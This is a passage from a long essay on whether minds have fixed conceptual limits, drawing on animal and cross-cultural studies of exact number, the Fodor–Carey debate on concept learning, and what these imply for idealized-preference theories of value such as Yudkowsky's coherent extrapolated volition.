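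Sets of nine or ten blocks would have helped to show whether Alex knew the exact value of "eight" or took it to mean "the most". He used the word "none" when nothing on a tray fitted the question. Pepperberg could have asked him which colour was "eight" when the only large set had ten blocks. Alex should then have said "none" if he knew the exact value, but named the colour of the ten blocks if he took "eight" to mean "the most".

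Alex also answered to a person, who could have cued him by accident. *The Social Relevance of Numbers* describes Clever Hans, a horse in the early 1900s who seemed to tap out the answers to sums but was watching his questioner for a sign to stop. Accidentally giving Alex an answer would have been much harder, because he chose from more than 100 spoken words and could not just wait for a signal. The Kyoto tests avoid the problem altogether, since a computer runs them and delivers the food.

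In his last experiments, Alex added numerals hidden under cups and got 9 of 12 trials right (Callaway, 2012). He died before Pepperberg could take the work further. Sheba could also add numerals, without special training. Both animals evidently treated a numeral as standing for a quantity and not just as the name of a picture, but only Alex inferred the value of a numeral that nobody had taught him. Pepperberg tentatively suggests that this was because he had the richest training with symbols of any of these animals. He knew, for example, that "green" is a colour, and he could say whether two objects differed in colour, shape or material. This explanation can't be checked with only one parrot.

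### Crows, monkeys and pigeons

Other species have learned to use numerals in more varied ways. Crows recognise Arabic numerals and can respond with the matching number of pecks or calls, according to *Exploring the Neural Substrates of Number Sense*, a 2026 review. In the 1980s, a chimpanzee called Lana used a joystick to remove one, two or three boxes from a screen to match a numeral (*Lana chimpanzee learns to count by Numath*, 1989). In the final trials, she had to remember how many boxes she had already removed, and she was right over 80 percent of the time.

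These tasks come closer to counting than naming a set does, because the animal has to keep track of its own actions and stop at the right point. But Lana's numerals were all within the range of small-set tracking, and neither result shows an animal working out the meaning of a new numeral.

Animals can learn many symbols. *Recognition ability of untrained neural networks to symbolic numbers* mentions monkeys that linked 26 symbols to quantities from 0 to 25. Pepperberg adds that monkeys trained with symbols tell large quantities apart much better than untrained monkeys do, especially when the quantities differ by only one, so symbols give monkeys some of the benefit they give people. The monkeys' difficulty is how slowly they learn symbols, rather than how many they can hold. *Semantic Associations between Signs and Numerical Categories in the Prefrontal Cortex* reports that two rhesus monkeys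 took months to learn just the numerals 1 to 4, and Pepperberg knows of no animal other than Alex that learned later numerals more easily.

Animals do generalise in other ways. *Columban Simulation Project 2.0* describes two monkeys that learned to put sets of one to four items in order, and four pigeons that had similar training with sets of up to three. Researchers then tested them on pairs that included new sets of up to nine. An animal can choose correctly between many such pairs by using the approximate number system to judge which set has more. It does not need to know that the next numeral after five means exactly one more.

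### Whether the chimpanzees have reached a fixed limit

No ape appears to have made the step that children make, despite willing pupils and patient teachers. But the apes' training differed from a child's in several ways, some more important than others, so this failure does not necessarily mean that apes cannot make the step.

The amount of practice probably matters least. Muramatsu and Matsuzawa (2023), in *Sequence Order in the Range 1 to 19 by Chimpanzees*, taught six chimpanzees to touch the numerals from 1 to 19 in order. Ai and her son Ayumu came to the test booth on 630 days over three years and eight months. They usually did four to six sessions a day, each with 50 trials and lasting three to five minutes. Each chimpanzee therefore did at least 126,000 trials, over between 126 and 315 hours. In the same period, a young Tsimane' child would hear less than 270 hours of speech from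 parents on all subjects. Such children overhear much more speech and many go on to school, but it is hard to argue that the chimpanzees had too little exposure to numerals.

The kind of practice is a more serious problem. A chimpanzee in Kyoto earns a piece of raisin or apple for each correct answer, and can earn it by learning each symbol separately. The task does not reward noticing a rule that covers all the symbols. A child hears the same counting list applied to stairs, fingers and sweets, and has her own reasons to care whether someone else got more. The chimpanzees were motivated in the ordinary sense, since they came even though they were free to stay away. But the researchers also kept the daily training easy so that the chimpanzees would keep coming.

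In an experiment described by Pepperberg, children aged three to five and monkeys received the same training, in which they had to match pictures by colour when they saw one symbol and by shape when they saw another. Both groups learned this, but only the children could apply the symbols to colours and shapes they had not seen before. This suggests that the difference is partly due to the learner and not only to the training. However, the children had been using words for years before the training, so the difference could also be due to what they already knew.

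Alex's results are another reason for caution. If he really inferred the meaning of "seven", then a mind can do this without human language and with a brain that has evolved separately from ours for some 300 million years. This doesn't show that a chimpanzee could do it. But before Alex was tested with 7 and 8, his record looked much like Ai's, and anyone who took it as proof of a fixed limit would have been wrong.

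The case for a fixed limit is still stronger for chimpanzees than for any human group in these studies. The Pirahã classes lasted months and used a foreign language, while Ai had decades of daily work with people who adapted the tasks to her. Many adults from communities with few number words have also learned to count, but no chimpanzee is known to have gone beyond the numerals it was taught. Scientific American's *Champ Chimp* reports that Ai never seemed to grasp that every number has a larger one after it. However, the article mentions no specific test of this idea, and children usually don't understand it until about age five and a half.

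A stronger case would need animals that had all the ingredients children have and still failed, and nobody seems to have set up such a test. *A Review of the Model/Rival (M/R) Technique for Training Interspecies Communication* describes an attempt to teach Alex to recite a string of number words adapted from Korean, as small children recite a count list. But his trainers deliberately kept the string separate from the English words he used for quantities, so he had no chance to connect the two.

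The Kyoto chimpanzees are better suited to this kind of test. They have learned the order of the numerals up to 19, and one of them, Pal, ordered two-digit numerals without a mistake. Apart from Ai, none of them had used numerals for the size of a set. Researchers could teach the other five what 1 to 4 mean and then test them with five or six dots. Ai could take the same test that Alex passed, because she knows where 12 and 13 come in the sequence but, as far as the published work shows, has never learned how many things they stand for.

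If all six failed, the lack of a list could no longer explain the failure. The result would be more convincing if young chimpanzees in other laboratories also failed after learning to touch one item for each step along the list, and if children who could not yet count succeeded with the same lessons, touchscreen and rewards. A single chimpanzee that chose 12 for twelve dots on the first attempt, and did not choose it for fourteen, would be strong evidence against a fixed limit.

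## Philosophical arguments for and against fixed limits

Experiments can refute a fixed limit much more easily than they can prove one, so people who believe in such limits usually rely on general arguments about how minds work. The concept of exact number is a good test of these arguments because researchers have studied people who have it, people who may lack it and people who are still acquiring it.

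### Fodor's argument that learning adds nothing new

The American philosopher Jerry Fodor argued from the 1970s onwards that people cannot learn to think anything they could not already think. *Fodor on concepts* (2013), a post on a linguistics blog, explains the argument with an invented word, "miv". Someone looks at cards and gets a cookie for each miv card she identifies. The miv cards are the ones that are both red and square. To learn the word, she has to guess that "miv" means "red and square" and check her guess against the rewards. She can only make this guess if she can already think "red and square", so she learns which thought goes with the word but does not gain a new thought.

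The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If people learn concepts, they do so by forming hypotheses and testing them.
2. To form the right hypothesis, a learner must already be able to think what the concept means.
3. So nobody can learn a concept that they could not already think.

Fodor believed that people think in an inborn "language of thought", a system of mental symbols that combine like words. Its expressive power is the range of thoughts that its symbols can combine to express. According to lecture notes from the University of Warwick, Fodor concluded that a person knows, without learning it, at least one language that is as powerful as any she can ever learn.

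Fodor also held a more extreme view, known as Mad Dog Nativism, that every concept with a simple word of its own is inborn, including the concept of a carburettor. Carey (2014) treats this view and Fodor's claim about expressive power as separate challenges, and only the claim about expressive power matters for fixed limits.

Fodor's view implies that fixed limits exist, because a mind can never learn to think what its inborn symbols cannot express. But it puts exact number within everyone's reach. Speakers of Shipibo-Konibo count into the thousands, so on this view they could express "exactly seven" from birth. The Pirahã could too, unless they are born with a different language of thought. The argument also gives no way to find out in advance where the limits are. If someone learns a concept, it was within reach, but if she fails, she may not have found the right hypothesis yet.

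The number experiments can't easily refute Fodor either. The philosopher Georges Rey objects that Carey fails to distinguish between having a concept and showing that one has it. The English speakers in Boston who repeated the news had the concept of seven but could not use it, and a follower of Fodor can say the same about anyone who fails the cup task. This protects the theory, but it also means the theory predicts very little about who will match seven spools correctly.

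In *Don't Trust Fodor's Guide in Monte Carlo*, Deigan (2021) argues against the second premise. People sometimes do things by luck that they have no ability to do, like a beginner who sinks a basketball from the far end of the court. Many cognitive scientists think the mind generates hypotheses partly at random. If so, Deigan argues, a learner could come up with a hypothesis by luck that she had no ability to form, test it, and keep it as a new concept.

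This may help defend the idea that people learn concepts, but it does less to show that learning can increase expressive power. A random process can only produce hypotheses that the learner's mental symbols can express. Similarly, someone typing at random may produce a sentence she would never have thought of, but not a letter missing from the keyboard.

### Carey's reply

Carey thinks learners can create more powerful symbols than they started with, through a process she calls Quinian bootstrapping, after the philosopher W. V. Quine. She gives an example from the history of mathematics (Carey, 2004), where "number" at first covered only the positive whole numbers and later included zero, fractions, negative numbers and irrational numbers like pi.

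A child learning to count memorises the count list as a string of words without meanings. She also learns what the first few words mean by storing a model of a small set for each, such as one imagined item for "one" and two for "two". She can then check whether "two" fits a pair of shoes by matching the shoes to her model one to one. Eventually she notices that each step along the list means one more item in the set. She assumes this holds for the whole list, including words for which she has no model.

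Neither ingredient contains the number seven, because small-set tracking stops at three or four and the memorised list has an order but does not represent quantity. Carey (2011), in *Precis of the origin of concepts*, concludes that the new system is more powerful than the ones the child builds it from. If she is right, Fodor's conclusion is false, and a list of inborn abilities is not enough to determine what a mind can come to think.

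The findings on number support part of Carey's account. Tsimane' adults were rarely exact beyond the highest number they could count to, as expected if the count list supplies something essential. But some Tsimane' children understood exact equality before they could count, and others counted well without grasping the principles behind counting. Learning about number therefore seems less like a single discovery than Carey suggests.

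Carey also writes in *Math Schemata and the Origins of Number Representations* (Carey, 2008) that the two number systems "do not exhaust the innate machinery" that children use. Fodor's supporters can ask whether the rest of this machinery could already express exact number.

### The twins who count differently

Rips, Asmuth and Bloomfield press a similar objection with a story about three-year-old twins, Fran and Jan (*Giving the boot to the bootstrap*, 2006). Both can recite the numbers up to "nine" and know what "one", "two" and "three" mean. Both then infer that each word on the list stands for one more item than the word before. Fran goes on to learn "ten", "eleven" and so on, but a "diabolic parent" teaches Jan a list that goes back to "none" after "nine" and starts again. Shown eleven cookies, Fran says "eleven" and Jan says "one", which is also Jan's answer for 21 cookies.

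Jan always follows the rule that the twins inferred, moving one word along her list whenever someone adds a cookie. But she has only ten numbers, arranged in a circle, while the whole numbers go on forever. So the rule alone can't give Fran the whole numbers. Fran must also know that her list has a first word, never loops back and never reaches the same word from two different places. Rips and colleagues argue that a child who knew all this would no longer need the inference that was supposed to explain her knowledge.

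The philosophers Margolis and Laurence reply in *How to learn the natural numbers* (2008) that the story gives the twins too little to start with. If Jan already understands "one" to mean exactly one, she can't also use it for eleven cookies. The story works only if "one" might have meant "one, or eleven, or 21" all along. But similar doubts apply to every word. For all anyone can tell, a child who calls cats "cats" might also be prepared to use the word for Australian chickens.

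This is a good reply, but it requires the child to have exact concepts of one, two and three before she begins to count, and Margolis and Laurence suggest that these come from an inborn number module. They thus defend learning from the count list by assuming more innate knowledge of number than Carey does. *Bootstrapping of integer concepts* (Pantsar 2021) takes up a stronger version of the challenge and proposes a solution.

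Real children sometimes resemble Jan. The 2012 paper on the computer model described below quotes an interview with a child who thought that numbers reached "a million and ninety-nine" and then started again from zero. When asked about a million one hundred, the child wished there were such a number but said there wasn't. So Rips and his co-authors are right that knowing how to count is not enough to know that numbers never end. But people can represent seven spools exactly without knowing that. As Margolis and Laurence point out, someone can have the concept of three without the concept of a prime number, and likewise the concept of seven without a general concept of the whole numbers. The twins are therefore more of a problem for explanations of the infinite sequence than for explanations of how people come to match a particular set exactly.

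### A computer program that learns to count

Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2012), in *Bootstrapping in a language of thought*, answered the charge of circularity by building a learner whose starting equipment anyone can inspect. It is a computer program that searches for other, smaller programs, each of which takes a set of objects and returns a number word. It builds them from 15 basic operations:

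- three tests for whether a set has exactly one, two or three items
- four operations on sets, such as picking out an item or removing it
- four logical operations: "and", "or", "not" and "if"
- three operations on the count list, such as finding the next word
- recursion, which allows a program to use itself as one of its own steps

A short program can count by combining these operations, though none of them is counting by itself. If the set has one item, the program gives the word "one". Otherwise, it removes an item, finds the word for what is left, and gives the next word on the list. For three cookies, it removes one, which leaves two, and then another, which leaves one. It gives "one" for the single cookie, then the next word, "two", for two cookies, and the next, "three", for all three.

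The learner receives examples of sets paired with words, and each word appears about as often as it does in speech to small children. It uses Bayes' rule to compare candidate programs. A program's probability is proportional to how plausible it was beforehand, multiplied by how well it predicts the examples. Shorter programs start out more plausible, and programs that use recursion start with a penalty, which was a factor of roughly 70 billion in the main simulation.

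At first the learner favours a program that covers only "one". It then adds "two" and "three", and later switches to the counting program, which covers every word on its list. This last change is sudden because of the model's settings. For any larger set, a program that covers only the first three words picks at random among ten words. With the assumed error rate, each example of a larger set therefore favours the counting program by a factor of about 3.6 on average. If the two programs are otherwise about equally plausible, it takes about 20 such examples to outweigh the penalty on the counting program.

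The researchers also tested the learner on a number system like Jan's. They labelled sets of six as "one", sets of seven as "two" and so on, and the learner acquired the looped system. When given ordinary examples, it didn't learn a looped system, because loops need a longer program and give the wrong words for larger sets. So the whole numbers were no more built into the learner than the loops were. But the researchers gave the learner the count list, and they acknowledge that it doesn't work out that the list never returns to an earlier word.

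### What the program concedes to Fodor

The researchers explain novelty as old pieces combined in new ways. The system of symbols stays the same throughout, so the counting program was among the possible combinations before the learner saw any examples. This concedes Fodor's main point, because the learner ended up with a program it had never used, but the range of programs it could express did not grow. Rips, Asmuth and Bloomfield (2013) conclude in their reply, *Can statistical learning bootstrap the integers?*, that the model fits Fodor's view of learning better than Carey's.

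The concession is smaller than it sounds, because 15 general operations can produce infinitely many programs, whereas Fodor's extreme view requires a separate inborn concept for nearly every simple word. Piantadosi and colleagues add that a slightly richer version of their language could express any computation. If thinking is a form of computation, even the concept of a bureaucrat would then be a combination of simple operations. A person with such a language could never increase its expressive power, but only because it could already express every computation. Fodor's argument shows that learning cannot take a mind beyond its starting range, but that range could be wide.

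The model also shows what a missing tool might be. Without a count list, the learner has no words for sets of four or more, however many examples it sees. But the learner could still use the same operations to compare two visible sets by removing one item from each until either runs out, which needs recursion but no list. Similarly, people in the Pirahã village Frank studied matched a plain row of spools almost perfectly but could not keep an exact total in mind.

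More recent work tries to assume less at the start. Das, Cheyette and colleagues, in *One is a dot, two is a pair, three is a trend*, object that the 2012 model already has the operations it needs for the final concept. In their own model, a learner who knows "one", "two" and "three" has seen twice that moving to the next word in the list goes with adding one item. Because this seems like more than a coincidence, the learner invents a new kind of symbol that means "one more than the word before". The learner can then understand "five" as one more than four without imagining five objects.

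This explains why children don't make the leap after learning only "two", when they have seen just one matching step. It also fits experiments in which extra practice with small numbers helped children who already knew those words, a result the 2012 model doesn't predict. Das and her co-authors believe that they have answered Fodor. However, their learner also starts with a general mental grammar that can in principle express new kinds of symbol, although it has difficulty reaching them. The count list makes an already possible thought easier to find, which Fodor could accept.

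In practice, how hard a concept is to reach may matter more than whether a mind can express it at all. *A model of conceptual bootstrapping in human cognition* starts from the observation that people consider only a few options at a time, yet develop very complex ideas by storing and reusing earlier concepts. A concept too complicated to build from scratch may be only one step from a concept that someone already has. If so, many apparent limits come from limited resources and depend on the order in which people learn things.

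### Problems, mysteries and cognitive closure

The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguishes between problems, which people have not yet solved but could, and mysteries, which are beyond human abilities in principle. The philosopher Colin McGinn developed this idea into a theory of cognitive closure. A mind is closed to a feature of the world if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to grasp that feature. A dog's mind, for example, is closed to the properties of electrons. McGinn thinks human minds are closed to the explanation of how the brain produces consciousness, and to the nature of free will and the self.

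His reasoning has roughly this form:

1. The human mind is an evolved organ, and like any other organ it can do some things and not others.
2. People understand things by breaking them into parts and finding laws for how the parts combine, and consciousness does not seem to yield to this method.
3. Philosophers have been baffled by consciousness for centuries, although it presumably has a natural explanation.
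4. So the best explanation of their failure is that the answer lies beyond human concepts.

A similar argument could have led an observer who knew only about the two non-verbal number systems to conclude, wrongly, that humans could never grasp exact numbers such as seven. People learned to grasp them with the help of fingers, lists and marks. The title of Vlerick (2014), *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure*, states the general point. Inborn limits on what people can do unaided do not entail McGinn's conclusion, which is about what they can do with any aid.

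A long history of failure is also weak evidence of a fixed limit. People did arithmetic for thousands of years without the number line, even though they were capable of understanding it. But someone eventually invented the number line, whereas nobody has produced a generally accepted explanation of consciousness, and past successes don't guarantee that anyone will.

### Truths that people can represent but not intuitively grasp

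Michael Vlerick and Maarten Boudry make a different objection in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017), which distinguishes two kinds of failure. People are representationally closed to something if they can never produce a true theory of it. They are psychologically closed to a theory if they can never grasp it intuitively, even when they have it.

People can find a false theory easy to grasp and an accurate one unintuitive. Ptolemy's astronomy, in which the Sun goes round the Earth, is easy to grasp but false. Quantum mechanics makes accurate predictions about particles, but hardly anyone finds it intuitive that a particle can be in two places at once. Vlerick and Boudry argue that McGinn gives evidence only of psychological closure, because he describes how bewildering consciousness seems and then concludes that no human could find the true theory. They quote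 the philosopher Robert McCauley, who points out that a moving Earth and deadly microscopic organisms once seemed as contrary to common sense as quantum mechanics does now.

Notation allows people to represent differences that their intuition will probably never register. Large numbers are an everyday example. Nobody can see or feel the difference between a crowd of 50,000 and a crowd of 50,001, and years of school don't change this, because the approximate number system remains approximate. Yet anyone who can read the numerals knows that the crowds differ by exactly one person.

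This makes bewilderment a poor sign of a fixed limit, but it does not prove that such limits don't exist. Vlerick and Boudry claim only to have shown that McGinn's argument fails. They also set a demanding standard for any better argument, which would have to show that a problem is out of reach for all possible future science.

On their account, representational understanding requires a coherent network of true ideas about a subject, so someone who copies out a correct equation and knows nothing else doesn't have it. A physicist clearly has this understanding if she can derive the equation, apply it to new cases and explain when it fails, even if she finds the equation strange. Their distinction is harder to apply to people in between, who can use a theory reliably but can't say why it works.

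### What a person with pen and paper can do

The most optimistic argument comes from the theory of computation. The physicist David Deutsch has defended a well-known version, in which humans are "universal explainers" who can understand anything that can be understood. A simple form of the argument is this:

1. Any computation breaks down into simple steps of reading, writing and replacing symbols.
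2. A person with a pen, enough paper and enough time can carry out these steps.
3. Thinking is a form of computation.
4. So a person could in principle carry out whatever any other mind does when it thinks.

DragonGod, a user of the online forum LessWrong, also concludes that a person with enough motivation, intelligence and time could understand anything. Some concepts may be too large for human working memory, but writing things down overcomes this limit.

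This further conclusion does not follow from the four steps, because people can carry out a procedure without understanding it. Pirahã adults could complete a row of balloons without having a total in mind, and some Tsimane' participants could count out sets without knowing that later number words mean larger numbers. If people can follow a procedure as simple as counting without grasping its principles, they could also follow one with a trillion steps without grasping its principles.

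A defender could answer that understanding is itself a computation, so a person with pen and paper could carry it out too. But then the understanding might belong to the whole process on the page rather than to the person. She would be doing the work of another mind's brain cells, which don't understand the thoughts they help produce.

Several people in the LessWrong discussion raised other objections. One pointed out that nothing finite is strictly universal, since some programs are too large for any actual memory. Another noted that an ant's brain might also count as a universal computer, although nobody expects ants to learn physics. The usual reply is that humans have the right learning software and ants don't. This may well be true, but it is a claim about human psychology that the theory of computation can't establish. A third participant asked at what IQ a person becomes a universal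 learner. If there is no sharp boundary, minds more universal than the cleverest human's may be possible.

Time is just as serious a problem. Suppose one second of some mind's thinking takes a quadrillion simple steps. A person who worked through one step per second without sleeping would need about 32 million years to reproduce it. This is a resource limit rather than a fixed limit, since more time would remove it, but in practice it might as well be fixed because nobody will ever have that much time.

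Number systems show both the appeal of the argument and its weakness. With ten digits and a rule for combining them, people can write any whole number, so they needed no further invention to get from thousands to trillions. But a notation that can express every whole number can't necessarily express fractions or complex numbers. A system can be universal within one domain without being universal in general, and people couldn't list the missing kinds of number before someone thought of them.

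The universality argument and Fodor's argument are more compatible than they look. Both are consistent with the idea that learning never extends what a mind can express. They differ on how much a mind can express before any learning, and neither argument settles that question.

### From differences between people to differences between species

Apart from a few disputed animal cases, every successful learner of exact number in these studies was human. People everywhere have the same basic brain plan, the same two non-verbal number systems and the ability to learn a language. When someone from a community without number words learns to count, it shows that the lack of words was not a fixed limit, but not whether fixed limits exist between minds that differ in these basic features.

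The choice of concept makes the evidence even more one-sided. Other humans invented counting, so at least some human minds could grasp it, and teachers could pass it on in a form that suited human learners. Experiments of this kind can never include a concept that no human can grasp, because nobody could write the test or mark the answers.

A proposal by Chomsky would explain why success among humans might not carry over to other species. According to Izard and colleagues, he proposed that exact number comes with the capacity for recursion in human language. All humans could then grasp exact numbers, whether or not their language had words for them, and no other animal could. The adults who learned to count and the chimpanzees who never got beyond the numerals they were taught both fit this proposal. Alex the parrot does not, if he really inferred the meaning of "seven", and his case would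 suggest that even a large difference between brains need not create a fixed limit.

If the chimpanzees do have a fixed limit, people disagree about what follows for humans. One participant in the LessWrong discussion argues that humans built civilisations almost as soon, in evolutionary terms, as they were clever enough, so they are probably close to the minimum intelligence needed and far from the maximum. Others think humans crossed a threshold beyond which minds no longer differ in kind. Children's quick progress after learning "three" or "four" makes such thresholds plausible, but this threshold applies to only one concept, and some learners reach it years later than others.

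Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, doubt that minds fit on the ladder both sides usually imagine, with chimpanzees below humans and perhaps something else above. They describe general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments. Measuring it with a single score would require deciding how much each goal and environment counts, and different choices would give different but equally reasonable rankings. Humans learn languages easily but can't work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads or detect electrical fields in water. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI systems to combine superhuman abilities with errors few humans would make, and call this pattern "strange intelligence".

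Animal studies of number fit this picture. Ai the chimpanzee probably estimated more precisely than most adults who can count, but she never learned how a count list works. Researchers can usefully ask whether she can learn the meaning of 12 from its place in a sequence, but not whether her number sense ranks above or below a person's.

Without a single scale for ranking minds, nobody can argue that humans must fail to understand another mind simply because it ranks as far above them as they rank above chimpanzees. Fixed limits could still exist, however. A mind with very different strengths might form concepts that suit those strengths and that people find extremely hard to learn, even if it is worse than people at many other things.

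## What the findings imply for defining values by what a better-informed person would want

Many philosophers define what is good for a person by what she would want under better conditions, because she may currently be misinformed or in a hurry. Any method that does this is an idealization procedure.

Better conditions could mean more facts, more time to think or new concepts, and it often isn't clear which a philosopher means. The number experiments suggest the difference matters, since the Nicaraguan homesigners dealt with money for decades without acquiring the counting routine that most children learn from other people.

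### What each procedure adds

In 1952 the philosopher Roderick Firth proposed that an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows every non-moral fact, can imagine all of them vividly, is impartial, calm and consistent, and is otherwise a normal human being. The same observer judges everyone's acts, so the theory defines right and wrong but not what is good for a particular person.

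In 1986, Peter Railton imagined an advisor for each person, who is that same person with complete knowledge of herself and her surroundings, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and no errors in reasoning about how to get what she wants. Railton asks what this advisor would want her ordinary self to want if she were back in her ordinary self's position. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk. His advisor, Lonnie-Plus, knows that Lonnie is dehydrated and that milk would make it worse, so he would want Lonnie to want clear fluids.

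In reflective equilibrium, a method that John Rawls made famous, a person compares her judgments about particular cases with her general principles and revises whichever she trusts less until they fit together. This mainly takes time and doesn't require a perfect being. In the "wide" version, she also considers rival theories, which may introduce new concepts, but someone must already have thought of those theories.

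Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, applies idealization to the practical question of what goal people should give to an AI much more intelligent than they are. He starts with Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in one sense Fred wants box B. Yudkowsky proposes that the AI should work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they would like to be and had developed further together. It should then act on the wishes that agree. He called the essay obsolete before he had finished it, but it is still the best-known statement of the idea.

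| Procedure | Facts | Time to think | New concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firth's ideal observer | All non-moral facts | Not specified | Implied by knowing all the facts |
| Railton's advisor | All facts about the person and her situation | Unlimited powers of thought | Implied by knowing all the facts |
| Reflective equilibrium | Those the person happens to learn | The main ingredient | Only if someone supplies them |
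| Yudkowsky's extrapolation | Yes | Yes | Yes, explicitly |

Full information seems to require new concepts, because nobody can know that a pile contains exactly 71 nuts without some way to represent 71. So when Firth and Railton imagine a fully informed person, they also give that person new concepts, though they don't list these separately.

Yudkowsky imagines Fred, a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence, and asks what the code of a good AI should look like. To answer, Fred would need years of education, new skills, and answers to moral questions he doesn't yet know how to ask. Different possible versions of Fred would write different programs. Yet Fred already has some relevant wishes. He wouldn't want a machine to cover the solar system with paperclips, even though he doesn't know what a paperclip or a solar system is.

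Yudkowsky calls the gap between a person and her extrapolated wishes "distance". At a short distance, she would readily agree with a conclusion once someone explained it. At a medium distance, she would need a long education before it seemed obvious. At a long distance, she would find the conclusion incomprehensible. Learning to count is a medium-distance change for an adult who has never done it, and one of the few that researchers have studied in detail.

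### A trader with two piles of nuts

Suppose a trader who doesn't use exact numbers wants the larger of two piles of nuts, one with 7 nuts and the other with 8. Her Weber fraction is 0.15, so her estimates have standard deviations of 1.05 and 1.2. When she compares the piles, the error in her estimate of the difference has a standard deviation of √(1.05² + 1.2²), or about 1.6, while the real difference is 1. She will pick the larger pile about 73 percent of the time.

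She can do better by looking again. If her errors on separate looks are independent, the average of n looks has a spread of 1.6/√n. To be right 99 percent of the time, she needs to reduce the spread until the real difference is 2.33 times as large, which takes 14 looks.

| Piles | Right after one look | Looks needed for 99% | Time, at one look per second | Pairs needed to be certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
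| 7 and 8 | 73% | 14 | 14 seconds | 7 |
| 70 and 71 | 53% | about 1,200 | 20 minutes | 70 |
| 700 and 701 | 50.3% | about 120,000 | 33 hours | 700 |

The last column is for one-to-one matching, in which she pairs off nuts from the two piles until one pile runs out. When the piles are ten times bigger, pairing takes ten times as long and looking takes a hundred times as long. More thinking can therefore replace the missing tool when the piles are small, but it soon takes far too long as they grow.

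Even this is optimistic, because her errors probably aren't independent. The way the nuts lie can make the same pile look bigger every time. If 30 percent of the variance in her errors is the same on every look, she can never be right about 7 and 8 more than 87 percent of the time, however many times she looks, unless she rearranges the nuts between looks.

She also has to keep a record. If she only notes which pile looked bigger each time and goes with the majority, she needs about 1,900 looks to tell 70 nuts from 71. She could find the majority by adding a pebble to one of two heaps after each look and then pairing off the heaps. But if she can pair off pebbles, she could have paired off the nuts instead.

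An advisor like Railton's could tell her which pile is larger. She would understand the advice, just as Lonnie can drink water without knowing what dehydration is. So people who lack a concept can sometimes still benefit from it, as long as the advice uses terms they understand. But she would need the advisor again for the next trade, whereas pairing works every time without an advisor.

The trader wants more nuts whether or not she can count. Defining her values by what she would want if she were better informed is harder if learning to count would also change what she wants.

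### Counting and fairness among Tsimane' children

Jara-Ettinger, Gibson and colleagues, in *Native Amazonian children forego egalitarianism in merit-based tasks* (2015), tested whether counting affects children's ideas of fairness. They worked with 70 Tsimane' children aged 3 to 12 from six communities. Two researchers judged from a give-a-number task whether each child could count, without knowing the child's age, schooling or answer to the fairness question.

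Each child saw paper cutouts of two children who had gone to pick bananas. One had worked hard and brought back 18, while the other had made little effort and brought back four. The child then divided either four or ten paper cookies between the two. The researchers left out nine children who couldn't point to the harder worker, and five who gave the harder worker fewer cookies.

| Children | Gave the harder worker more | Split the cookies equally |
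|---|---|---|
| Could count, four cookies | 9 | 3 |
| Could count, ten cookies | 8 | 3 |
| Could not count, four cookies | 9 | 8 |
| Could not count, ten cookies | 5 | 11 |

Overall, 74 percent of the children who could count rewarded merit, compared with 42 percent of those who couldn't. The second group had no clear preference either way, since 14 children rewarded merit and 19 split the cookies equally. (The running text of the article has these two figures the wrong way round, but its list of individual answers gives them as here.)

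Whether children could count predicted how they shared, even after the researchers accounted for age and the number of cookies. Age and years at school did not predict sharing. The odds of rewarding merit were about 4.6 times as high for children who could count, although with so few children the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.1 to 19.

That analysis did not include schooling, and the children who could count had spent more time at school. One check is to compare only children with one to three years of school, since both groups include some. Among these, 10 of the 16 who could count rewarded merit, compared with 9 of the 25 who couldn't. The difference is in the same direction but small enough to be due to chance.

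### New values or a new way to act on old ones

Jara-Ettinger and colleagues break the task into three steps. A child has to see that the harder worker deserves more, decide how many more cookies that means, and hand out the right number. Counting could help with either of the last two steps even if it has no effect on the first.

Children evidently take the first step before they can count well. The researchers cite an experiment in which three-year-olds had to share out one big cookie and one small one, so the shares couldn't be equal. The children tended to give the big one to whoever had contributed more.

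The Tsimane' children's individual answers support the same conclusion. When children who couldn't count divided four cookies, nine gave the harder worker more and none gave less. A split of three and one is within the range of small-set tracking. With ten cookies, four of these children gave the harder worker six and three gave the harder worker four (the researchers left out these three). These splits fall just above and below five, so they look more like failed attempts to share equally than decisions about merit. Only one child who couldn't count gave the harder worker seven or more of the ten, compared with six of the eleven who could count. Children who couldn't count seem to have been willing to reward merit when the numbers were small enough to manage.

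This is a pattern in a few dozen answers, and the effect of the number of cookies was not statistically significant. It also doesn't explain why, with only four cookies, about half of the children who couldn't count still split them equally, compared with a quarter of those who could. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues suggest that children like exact rules that they can justify to others, and that an equal split is the only such rule available before they can count. They also suggest that learning to count draws attention to the idea that things like merit come in amounts. This second effect would be closer to a change in values.

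On balance, the study is better evidence that counting helped children act on a preference they already had than that it changed their values. It can't show that any child's values changed, because it compared different children at one time. A stronger test would give a group of children the fairness task, teach half of them to count, and then give them all the task again. It would also use three or five cookies, so that children would have to favour someone.

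If this reading is right, a child's judgements after she learns to count can represent what she valued a year earlier, since at both ages she thinks that the harder worker deserves more. But anyone who inferred the younger child's values from her behaviour would have concluded that she believed in equal shares. An observer needs to know which conceptual tools, such as counting, people lack before treating their choices as evidence of what they value.

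### The order of the lessons

An idealized person has to learn an enormous amount, and what she ends up wanting may depend on what she learns first. Railton argues in a footnote that we can often say how someone's desires would change if she learned one new fact, so we might work out what the fully informed person would want by adding many such changes together. This works only if the order of the changes makes no difference to the final result, which he admits is "a big 'if'".

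In arithmetic, the order in which people learn things seems to affect how they think along the way but not the answers they eventually reach. The Oksapmin, the Awetý and the Shipibo-Konibo learn very different ways to count, but they would all agree about seven plus eight, because anyone who gets it wrong can check with a pile of stones. How people learned can still leave traces in their thinking. For example, schooled Mundurukú adults spaced only the Portuguese number words evenly along a line.

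People can check a count against a pile of stones, but there may be no similar way to check values. Suppose one trader learns to count by dividing food equally among households, and another by working out wages. They will agree about sums, but nobody knows whether they would agree about how to share a windfall. The philosopher Connie Rosati raised this kind of problem for full-information theories in 1995. If the order in which a person learned the facts would change what she wanted, then "what she would want if fully informed" has no single answer.

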